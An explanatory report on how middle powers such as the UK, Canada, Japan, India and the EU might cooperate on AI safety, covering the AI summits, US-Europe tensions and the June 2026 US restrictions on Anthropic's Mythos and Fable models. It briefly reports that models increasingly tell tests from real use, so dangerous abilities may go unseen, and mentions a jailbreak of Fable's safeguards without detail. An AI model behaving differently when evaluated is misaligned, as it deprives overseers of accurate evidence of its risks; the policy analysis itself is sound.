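# The role of middle powers in international AI safety cooperation

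## What is a middle power, and what does AI safety cooperation involve?

A middle power is a state that has significant economic and diplomatic influence but is not a great power. In AI politics, the term refers more narrowly to countries such as the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and India, and usually the European Union, that have money, researchers and influence but could not lead the development of the most advanced AI alone. American companies build the strongest systems, and Chinese companies follow some months behind.

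AI safety cooperation is joint work between states to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. These harms include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons development, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Such harms would spread beyond the country whose companies trained the model, so even a state that will never build a frontier model (one among the most capable that developers can currently build) has reason to care how others build theirs.

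Until early 2025, the United States helped lead international cooperation on AI safety. Its relations with its allies have since worsened, and politicians and scholars have begun to ask whether middle powers, especially the EU and the UK, could take over some of that role. The answer depends a good deal on which states count as middle powers and what kind of cooperation is meant.

### Three tests, four countries

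The idea of a middle power dates back to at least the sixteenth century, when the diplomat Giovanni Botero placed a class of middling states between the great and the small. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the label after 1945 to claim a role for their countries in the United Nations. In *The Middle Power Moment*, a survey for the Carnegie Endowment, Patrick (2026) finds no agreed definition, thresholds or list of middle powers. Scholars mostly use one of three tests: a state's resources, its behaviour, or its position between the great powers.

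Resources are the easiest criterion to check. Patrick suggests that, with the United States and China at the top, most other members of the G20, the forum of large economies, could in principle qualify as middle powers. This broad group includes both Russia and Canada, and their resources are a poor guide to how either would use them.

Higgott (2026), who developed the behavioural test with Andrew Cooper and Kim Nossal, describes a middle power as a state that builds coalitions on particular issues, works through international institutions and seeks outcomes that benefit everyone. Patrick adds that it must be credibly independent or, in the words of the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, "nobody's deputy sheriff". Higgott now thinks the original description was too flattering, since middle powers were never so well behaved and many other states also seek compromise. The test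 is also somewhat circular, because if only cooperative states count as middle powers, then middle powers cooperate by definition.

One way to define a middle power is by its position in a hierarchy of states. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Stuck in the Middle* defines it as a state in a lasting unequal relationship with a great power, with no prospect of overturning that relationship. Higgott locates today's "middle" where American and Chinese interests intersect. States there often hedge, keeping ties with rival great powers to avoid depending wholly on either.

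Canada meets the criteria most easily. It has the resources and the diplomatic tradition, and it calls itself a middle power. Its independence is less obvious because it relies on the United States for much of its security, but Higgott points out that it has rebuffed President Trump at great economic cost while staying firmly inside NATO.

Japan easily meets the resource test and closely fits the positional one, since Higgott describes it as nurturing its economic ties to China while siding with the United States on security. It also partly meets the behavioural test. In his speech *The Future of Multilateralism*, the former British foreign secretary Hague (2026) names Japan among the "key middle powers" that joined a stand-in arrangement for settling trade disputes at the World Trade Organization.

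The UK is harder to classify. Hague counts it as a middle power, but Patrick expects British governments to resist the label, since the country is a former great power with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its conduct in AI fits the label well, since it started the international AI summits. Like every other close American ally, it has more difficulty with Evans's "deputy sheriff" test. As of January 2026, Patrick saw no European ally willing to endanger its security ties with Washington.

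India is the best hedger of the four. It belongs to BRICS, which includes China and Russia, and to the Quad, a security partnership with the United States, Japan and Australia. It works with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean, buys Russian oil and negotiates with China over their border. But India sees itself as a future great power. If it is right, it fails the positional test, which requires the inequality to last.

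### Does the European Union count?

The EU is too big to be a middle power if judged by size alone. Demertzis (2026), an economist at the European University Institute, notes that it is the world's largest trading bloc, with about 16% of global imports and exports, and the third-largest economy. The euro is the second most important currency. She argues that France, Germany or Italy might each be a middle power, but that the EU has the weight of a great power yet behaves "like a coalition of anxious medium-sized states".

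Her explanation is that member governments must agree unanimously on the most sensitive questions, so any one of them can block a decision, as Hungary did for a time with a €90 billion loan to Ukraine. On other questions they act separately, as they did over the war in Iran. The unanimity rule does not apply in every field. *From economic giant to geopolitical powerhouse* (2026), from Clingendael, the Dutch institute for international relations, distinguishes foreign and security policy, which requires unanimity, from fields such as the internal market, where the Union and its members share powers. Steven Blockmans, in a collection published by the Carnegie Endowment (2025), finds that the EU's influence is increasingly concentrated in the few areas where members have given Brussels regulatory power.

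AI safety involves both the EU's internal market and its foreign policy. The EU can act as one when it sets rules for selling AI models in Europe, which belong to the internal market, but a treaty with Washington or Beijing on military AI would be foreign policy, where its 27 member states can each take their own position. Even supply-chain diplomacy can divide them. The EU joined Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to secure AI supply chains, in late June 2026, after France initially opposed taking part, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

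Some writers still treat the EU as a central example of a middle power. Foreign Policy's *The EU Is the New Go-To Middle Power* (2026) argues that the EU already practises the diversification that others advocate, most notably in trade. The label seems fair for AI because the EU cannot lead frontier development alone. Its strength is uneven, however. Few states can match it in market regulation, but a single member can block a common position on foreign policy.

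### Carney's speech at Davos

The term "middle power" is popular now largely because of one speech. On 20 January 2026, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum that the rules-based international order had ended in "a rupture, not a transition". He accused great powers of using tariffs, finance and supply chains as weapons (Carney, 2026, *Davos 2026*). He also described the Czech dissident Václav Havel's example of a greengrocer who puts a communist slogan in his window only to avoid trouble, and said that countries should stop displaying their own version of the sign.

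Carney's practical argument was that a middle power negotiating alone with a dominant state does so from weakness, and that middle powers competing for that state's favour end up trying to outdo one another in obedience. They could combine instead, he argued, warning that "if we're not at the table, we're on the menu." He proposed what he called variable geometry, meaning different coalitions for different issues, rather than a standing bloc.

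Carney's speech had one sentence on AI in foreign policy, which said that Canada was cooperating with like-minded democracies so as not to have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", that is, between dominant states and the few companies that run the largest data centres. His concern was dependence, and the speech doesn't mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. A government could follow all of its advice on AI, by pooling computing power or backing a domestic developer, without making any model safer. Much of the writing on middle powers and AI has the same emphasis. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways to gain more control over the technology: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two AI superpowers, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge.

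Carney also did not specify whether he was addressing only the traditional Western middle powers or the states of the Global South as well, as *Whose Middle Power Moment?*, from the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA), observes. The speech supports both readings, since it mentions "like-minded democracies" on AI but also promotes new strategic partnerships with China and Qatar.

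### How concentrated frontier AI is

The case for calling all these states middle powers in AI rests on how unevenly investment, models and computing power are distributed. The table's figures for investment and models come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its figures for computing power are estimates by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, except for the EU figure, which comes from a chart in *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter by the bank MUFG that cites Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve.

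| | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) | Notable models, 2025 | Share of AI computing power, 2025 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 285.9 | 50 | about 75% |
| China | 12.4 | 30 | about 15% |
| Europe, including the UK | 20.9 | 2 | under 5% (EU only) |
| United Kingdom | 5.9 | 1 | no separate figure |
| France | 4.4 | 1 | marginal |
| Canada | 4.3 | 1 | no separate figure |
| India | 4.1 | none listed | no separate figure |
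| South Korea | 1.8 | 5 | no separate figure |
| Japan | 1.1 | none listed | marginal |

The UK, Canada, India and Japan together attracted about $15.4 billion in private investment, a little over 5% of the American figure. The gap is also widening, as private investment grew by 160% in the United States between 2024 and 2025 and by 7% in Europe.

None of the three columns is exact. The investment data leave out government money, which matters most for China. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese state-backed funds put $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. Epoch AI selects the "notable" models using criteria such as technical advance and citations, and the count changes as it adds entries. South Korea's science ministry later reported 59 American models, 35 Chinese and eight Korean for 2025, according to Brookings. On computing power, the Federal Reserve (2026) warns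 that the Chinese figures cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. These corrections mostly narrow the gap between China and the United States and change very little for other countries, with the partial exception of South Korea.

Ownership of AI computing power is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Brookings expects the same five to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers can approach such sums. If middle powers are to lead on AI safety, they will therefore have to do so without owning the systems they want to make safe.

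### Four kinds of cooperation

How much that matters depends on the task. Joint work on AI safety can demand anything from almost no commitment to giving up much of a government's freedom of action. The work can be divided into shared science, shared testing, incident reporting and binding limits, listed roughly from least to most demanding.

Shared science is the least demanding form of cooperation because no government has to change its policies. Governments nominate experts, who agree on what the evidence shows. The main example is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) appeared in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. States without frontier models can take part, and Rwanda and Chile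 both nominated representatives.

Shared testing demands more. States need technical staff who can carry out evaluations, which are structured tests of a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They also need access to the models, which developers control for unreleased systems. And they must trust one another with the results, since a finding about how a model helps with a cyberattack is sensitive. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model by the US company Meta, and found that small differences in method could shift the scores. They did not face the hardest problem, access, because Meta had published the model for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

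Incident reporting and alerts require someone to admit quickly that something went wrong. The EU's AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, which gives 27 countries one channel. Alerts between rival governments are harder, because a warning may expose a weakness or embarrass a national champion. Hague notes that NASA and China already warn each other of possible collisions in space. Both sides lose if satellites collide, and neither reveals much by giving a warning. It is much less clear whether a government that thinks it is in a race would see an AI incident the same way.

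Binding limits are the most demanding form of cooperation, because a state gives up something it might want to do and has to rely on others to do the same. The AI Act, for example, bans certain uses of AI across the Union, including social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. But these bans restrict uses within one market. No treaty yet caps how capable a frontier model may become, or sets conditions that every developer must meet before training one. Hague wants far more cooperation on AI, but would accept limits on militarily useful technology only with tough inspection and verification. Without them, he argues, an agreement constrains honest states while their adversaries ignore it.

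The order is only rough, since a reporting duty inside the EU, with a court to enforce it, is easier to run than a joint test between institutes that do not trust each other. But cooperation does depend more on the United States and China further along the scale. Scientists can assess published evidence without either government's consent, but a worldwide limit on frontier models would leave out nearly all the companies that build them if it bound neither country.

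### How the machinery grew

Most of the existing arrangements go back to the AI Safety Summit, which Britain, a middle power, hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States and China both attended. The declaration that followed singled out risks at the "frontier" of AI, including misuse and problems of control, and the participants commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*. Companies also came under pressure to show how they would keep their models safe.

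A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, brought safety frameworks from a wider set of companies and an interim version of the report. Governments there also agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The resulting network first met in San Francisco that November, with the United States as chair. It has since dropped the word "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

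France broke the pattern in February 2025 by renaming the Paris meeting the AI Action Summit and turning it towards investment. President Macron announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that researchers presented work on emerging threats in hastily booked hotels, while discussion of the safety report took place in a back room. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had not come to talk about AI safety and attacked countries that would burden the industry with rules.

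The United States and the United Kingdom both refused to sign the closing statement. The British government said that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not adequately address harder questions of national security. Observers widely attributed the American refusal to language on diversity and inclusion. The US government had reportedly already insisted that the statement leave out existential risk, the environmental impact of AI and the United Nations. According to RUSI's commentary, several other countries from the Bletchley process, which it does not name, also declined. About sixty countries signed, including China, India, Canada and Japan. This was the first summit where the Western allies openly split, and the UK stood apart from the other three middle powers discussed above, though its stated complaint was that the text did too little.

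Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that safety needed its own, narrower channels, and advised against trying to steer the next summit back to Bletchley's goals. India hosted that summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The Indian technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the second safety report that for India and the Global South, safety was closely tied to inclusion, and that fair access to computing power and data was also essential.

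The United States declined to back that second report, as news accounts said in February 2026. Bengio confirmed the decision, saying that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but would not put their country's name to the final version. The report's list of contributors shows that 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated representatives to the advisory panel, and the United States is not among them. The US Department of Commerce, whose name had appeared on the 2025 edition, did not answer a request to explain, so it remains unclear whether the United States objected to the content or to international undertakings in general.

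The refusal was limited in scope. Bengio and colleagues state that the report does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it, so Washington had no text to endorse or reject as it rejected the Paris statement. American academics helped to write the report, and Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. The UK's AI Security Institute shared the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Quebec. China nominated a representative to the panel.

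## What has strained relations between Europe and the United States, and how does it affect AI?

The split at the Paris summit came three weeks into President Trump's second term. Larger disputes over digital regulation, trade and territory followed between Europe and the United States. Few of them concerned AI directly, but they changed what European governments expect from Washington. In June 2026, an American order cut allies off from two of the most capable AI models.

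### Digital rules, tariffs and Greenland

On 21 February 2025, ten days after the Paris summit, Trump signed a memorandum against the "overseas extortion" of American technology companies. He threatened tariffs on countries that had regulations his administration considered unfair or that imposed digital services taxes, which are levied on the local revenue of large online platforms. The main regulatory targets were the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms deal with illegal content and other risks, and its Digital Markets Act, which restricts how dominant platforms treat their rivals.

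Canada gave up its digital tax in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Europeans have mostly resisted such pressure. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Digital Services Act. The US State Department then barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had championed the law. Britain has kept its digital tax and tightened its online rules. The US Embassy responded to Britain's June 2026 ban on social media for under-16s with a warning about the burden on American firms, according to Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026).

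The Europeans made more concessions on tariffs. In April 2025 Trump announced a 20% tariff on goods from the EU and 10% on those from the UK. The UK reached a deal in May that kept the 10% rate but lowered duties on cars. In July, after Trump threatened a 30% tariff, the EU accepted 15% on most of its exports. In a joint statement the next month, it said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind these tariffs did not authorise them, and Trump turned to a temporary global tariff under a different law.

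The dispute over Greenland did more damage because it concerned the territory of an ally. Greenland is a self-governing part of the Kingdom of Denmark, a NATO member, and Trump had said before his second inauguration that the United States should own it. On 17 January 2026 he threatened eight European countries, including Denmark, France, Germany and the UK, with tariffs of 10% from February and 25% from June unless Denmark agreed to sell. The European Parliament suspended work on approving the trade deal, and Carney gave his Davos speech during the crisis. On 21 January Trump ruled out using force and, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, withdrew the tariff threat, saying that they had the framework of a future agreement. Denmark did not sell Greenland, but the United States, which it relies on most for its defence, had threatened it economically.

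### The Tech Prosperity Deal

Chatham House argues that for two decades Britain put its relationship with Washington first in technology policy, expecting close ties to secure access to markets and frontier technology. The high point was the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal on AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy, which the two governments signed in September 2025 during Trump's state visit, amid talk of £150 billion in future investment. The deal bore directly on safety because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), were to exchange staff and work together to understand the abilities of advanced models.

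In December 2025 press reports said that Washington had suspended the deal, which included AI testing, because it was unhappy with progress in wider trade talks. In July 2026 Chatham House described the deal as still "reportedly, on ice". The freeze did not end technical cooperation. The two governments can test models without the deal, and both helped to test one of Anthropic's models before its release in June 2026.

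### How allies lost access to Mythos and Fable

The cut-off in June 2026 concerned Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because attackers could use it as easily as defenders, Anthropic did not release it to the public. In early April, through Project Glasswing, it gave a version called Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations so they could repair their own systems first. By June, these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

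Most of the partners Anthropic named were American technology companies and banks. Britain's AISI also had early access, but most other governments did not, and Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes a growing worry that these governments would come to depend on American firms for cybersecurity. The gap then seemed to be closing, as OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its specialised cyber model. On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would soon join Glasswing. The next day Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, subject to security checks.

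Also on 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily let the government test their most advanced models for 30 days before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for the general public, with safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, the more powerful model underlying it. The ban also covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off that night for everyone, including Americans.

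The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. The company said it had seen the technique used to find only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. According to press reports, the warning came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised it with senior officials. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told Congress that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders cannot easily judge whether the danger justified a worldwide ban.

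It is also unclear how many foreign partners lost a tool they were already using. The order named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the Glasswing partners had received the earlier Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA among the bodies that lost access, but also says its access was still under discussion a few days earlier. ENISA probably lost access it had been promised but had not yet received, since it began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

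The government withdrew the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the ban on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to a group of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

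The White House also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first time it had made such a request before a release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied on 26 June but said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It scheduled the general release for 9 July. Although this was a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received, OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse after seeing what had just happened to Anthropic.

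### An uncertain legal basis

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. He cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that requires a licence where goods or technology might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

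Lawyers quickly noticed that the order covered every foreigner, whatever their purpose, while the regulation concerns particular countries and military-intelligence users. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Mayer Brown, calls that scope unprecedented.

It is not even clear that using a model counts as exporting it. Someone in Paris who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export-control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules, provided that no underlying technology or source code was transferred. A bill before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now.

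The government could reply that access gives away part of the technology. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, a technique known as distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak, because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

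For allies, the procedure matters as much as the law. One official sent one company a confidential letter, without a published rule or prior notice, and the effects were worldwide within hours. Even if a court found such letters unlawful, a ruling would probably take longer than the 18 days these controls lasted.

### How Europe reacted

The European Commission's first response was restrained. On 14 June, its spokesman Thomas Regnier agreed that such models raise serious security concerns and called them a shared challenge, but said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). A day later, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation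 on frontier AI*). Both objected to Washington including Europeans in the restrictions, but neither questioned whether a government may restrict a dangerous model.

Britain asked Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban but did not get one. An anonymous source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* that there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, though this was not a formal reply. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's minister for AI, treated the matter as a defence issue because the most capable models now have uses in drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity.

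The G7 leaders met at Évian in France from 15 to 17 June, and the heads of the main AI companies joined them for lunch. They discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, and President Macron expected progress within weeks, according to Stargardter's Reuters article *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* finds that the talks settled nothing and that the Europeans were trying to join what was really a conversation between the White House and Anthropic. The EU later opened its own talks with the White House.

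Others concluded that Europe should build more of its own technology. French politicians called for faster support for Mistral, the French company that is the EU's main developer of advanced models. A group of British companies, including the defence firm BAE Systems, announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The Commission had a package of measures on technological sovereignty, covering cloud computing and open-source software. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty*, the package responds to fear that Washington could cut Europe off, much as earlier policies responded to dependence on the Chinese firm Huawei.

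The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that some European experts wanted large joint investment in European AI, while others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy. Carney took a middle position. Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that he said, in Ireland on his way to the G7, that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they now failed to build and diversify.

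### Which strains affect safety cooperation?

Events since January 2025 have strained the relationship in three ways that are easily confused. Europeans trust American security guarantees less, disagree with Washington about regulation, and now fear losing access to AI. These strains affect safety cooperation quite differently.

The loss of trust in US security guarantees affects AI least directly. It could make governments warier of sharing sensitive test results, but it can also make them more cautious about opposing Washington. A country worried about whether the United States would defend it has a reason to avoid new quarrels, including over AI.

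The disagreement over regulation matters most for incident reporting and binding rules. The EU's rules for the most capable models apply largely to American companies, so if Washington treats their enforcement as a trade barrier, a safety rule can lead to a tariff threat. But most of this dispute has been about taxes, online content and competition, which have little to do with loss of control or AI-assisted attacks. The two sides are closer on dangerous capabilities than the wider dispute suggests. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the Trump administration is now regulating powerful AI in a way it had indicated it would not.

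Europe and the United States differ more over procedure. RUSI points out that a published law lets the EU's AI Office demand information and test models, whereas the American executive order uses a classified threshold to determine which models the government sees first. A European regulator could agree that Fable 5 needed stronger safeguards and still object to using a secret letter to get them.

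Access to models affects safety cooperation most directly, because shared testing depends on it. Chatham House argues that denying foreign safety institutes and allies access to AI cyber capabilities weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis, without making the United States readier for one. It also notes that restricting a model just before release does not slow the development of the next one. More than 80 cybersecurity leaders said in an open letter that the June ban hindered people trying to find and fix software flaws.

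There is a case for the government's action. If a model can help attackers, every additional user adds some risk, and a government that has just learned of a hole in the safeguards may reasonably act before it has worked out who should be exempt. Anthropic had argued in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it eventually. This argument supports a short pause better than it supports the exemptions of 26 June, when the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American.

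Fear of losing access doesn't necessarily lead to more safety work. Much of the European response has focused on building domestic models and data centres, which would reduce dependence but could also add developers at or near the frontier. RUSI warns that some countries may instead turn to openly available models, many of them Chinese. Access to these models is harder to cut off, but that also makes them harder to restrict once a dangerous ability is discovered.

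### How deep does the rift go?

The transatlantic alliance remains in place. At the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025, members reaffirmed their commitment to defend one another and agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5% of GDP by 2035, as Trump had demanded. The Greenland crisis ended, at least for now, in a meeting with NATO's secretary general. In June 2026, European governments asked to be let back in and did not retaliate. The EU joined the US-led Pax Silica that month.

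Europe's commercial ties with the United States are even harder to loosen. Even Mistral, the obvious candidate for European independence, increasingly relies on Nvidia for chips and on Microsoft for finance and customers, according to Brookings. American companies have invested heavily in Britain for decades, and OpenAI's international programme includes data centres in Norway. The companies have noticed that their European customers are nervous. After the tariffs of April 2025, Microsoft promised to go to court if any government ordered it to suspend its cloud services in Europe.

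The dependence is partly mutual, since American chipmaking needs European lithography machines and optics. Brookings sees this as a reason for restraint on both sides. But mutual dependence did not prevent the June order, and its speed suggests that nobody in Washington had weighed European interests for long.

All this is better evidence of dependence than of trust. A government that cannot replace its cloud provider or its main military ally within a few years will stay close to both, whatever it thinks of them. Chatham House describes the UK and the United States as "commercially entwined but normatively estranged", which also fits much of Europe. European governments therefore have more reason than before to build channels for AI safety cooperation that do not depend on Washington, but very little freedom to build them against its wishes.

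It is harder to tell whether the June episode was an aberration. It lasted less than three weeks and ended with a worldwide reversal, which fits the view that it was a clumsy reaction to one reported flaw. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, takes it more seriously and expects harsher restrictions if AI progress accelerates and the best American models pull further ahead of the alternatives. On this view, the United States would have the means and motive to keep its strongest systems at home, whoever was president.

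Access has remained patchy even without an export ban. When ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, it had no access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AISI for testing before release.

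## Why might the rift give middle powers room to lead?

Franklin (2026) argued that the rift between Europe and the United States might have one good result, which is that China might listen to middle powers on AI safety once they stood further from Washington. Covi Franklin, who had worked for the UN World Food Programme for five years, published *The Atlantic Rift* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 16 February 2026. Other writers also want middle powers to lead, but some of their reasons would hold even without the rift.

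### Franklin's argument

Franklin first considers the argument that the United States should race to build the most advanced AI before China does. Supporters fear that a Chinese lead would entrench totalitarian rule, a fear he finds broadly reasonable. But he doubts that an American victory would end the danger. China would gain nothing by stopping, so it would probably rush to catch up, and he thinks someone is most likely to build a system that escapes control during a desperate rush. If China's system were unsafe, a safe American one would not reliably protect the world from it.

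He therefore wants basic safety limits everywhere. Since he saw little sign that Washington or Beijing would take the initiative, he turned to the middle powers. His argument has five steps:

1. China distrusted Western middle powers because they sided with the United States on most military and economic questions.
2. The rift weakens that reason for distrust.
3. Middle powers can therefore talk to China about AI safety more credibly than before.
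4. If China agreed to safety measures, people in the United States who want more caution would be in a stronger position.
5. A US administration after 2028, wanting to repair damaged relationships, might join measures that the other major powers had already accepted.

Franklin admits that much of this relies on "a heavy dose of hope". He does not expect China to start seeing Britain or the EU as allies, and would not want it to, because their values differ fundamentally. He is more worried about the United States, because influence over China may achieve little if American companies press on regardless, and he thinks the Trump administration is unlikely to change its basic outlook.

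### What would count against each step

Franklin's example of the old distrust is AUKUS, the 2021 security pact between Australia, the UK and the United States. But China came to Britain's Bletchley summit two years later, while the alliance was still strong, and signed the declaration. This suggests that such alliances weren't the main obstacle. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, reported that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. Singer was already urging Britain to discuss frontier safety with Beijing before Trump returned to office. He also thought Britain well placed to act as a bridge between Washington and Beijing, which suggests that its closeness to Washington was part of its appeal. Still, a general declaration is easy to sign, and Bletchley doesn't show that China would have trusted Britain with anything sensitive, such as details of an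 AI accident.

Franklin quotes the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, as evidence that the rift has changed Chinese attitudes. The newspaper welcomed recent visits by European leaders as a "pragmatic turn". This is weak evidence, since a party newspaper would welcome any distance between Europe and the United States. The claim would look wrong if Chinese officials continued to treat Europeans as part of an American bloc, or if Europeans kept such close military and technological ties to Washington that Beijing had no reason to see them differently. The EU's entry into Pax Silica in June 2026 is one such tie.

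Better access to Beijing would matter only if it changed what the two sides could discuss. Franklin takes China's new safety bodies and plans as a sign that it is open to serious talks. More meetings without new substance would be evidence against his view. So would a Chinese preference for settling safety questions directly with Washington. China could prefer this even if it trusted the Europeans completely, because they do not control the leading models.

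His claim about American politics depends on China setting an example. If China accepted stricter rules and its companies visibly followed them while staying competitive, Americans would find it harder to argue that safety means falling behind, and Anthropic's attitude to safety might win support over that of Elon Musk's xAI. China's signature alone would prove little. The claim would fail if Americans treated Chinese restraint as a trick, or as a chance to pull further ahead. Foreign support can also backfire. Anton Leicht writes in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that American safety advocates already have to deny wanting to import European ideas of governance.

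Nobody can test the hope for a more cooperative administration before 2029, but it would look weak if the leading candidates in both parties rejected foreign influence over American AI. Leicht expects that even a Democratic president would not encourage Europeans to regulate American AI companies, though an agreement the United States had helped negotiate might be more welcome than European law. Franklin himself sees a reasonable chance of critical advances towards human-level AI within three years, so a more cooperative president might arrive too late to influence them.

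### Rules for developers and talks about incidents

Franklin proposes two ways for middle powers to use their influence. The first is to require every developer that operates in their territory to be open about its safety practices and report incidents. Companies would comply to keep their customers there, whatever the US or Chinese government thought. The second is to create international legal frameworks that make developers liable for misuse across borders.

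This approach doesn't require Chinese trust or a transatlantic rift, and the EU adopted its AI Act before the rift began. The rift may even make the approach harder. Leicht argues that foreign rules for technology companies worked best when technocrats wrote them and few politicians noticed, but that the US administration now watches closely who regulates US companies.

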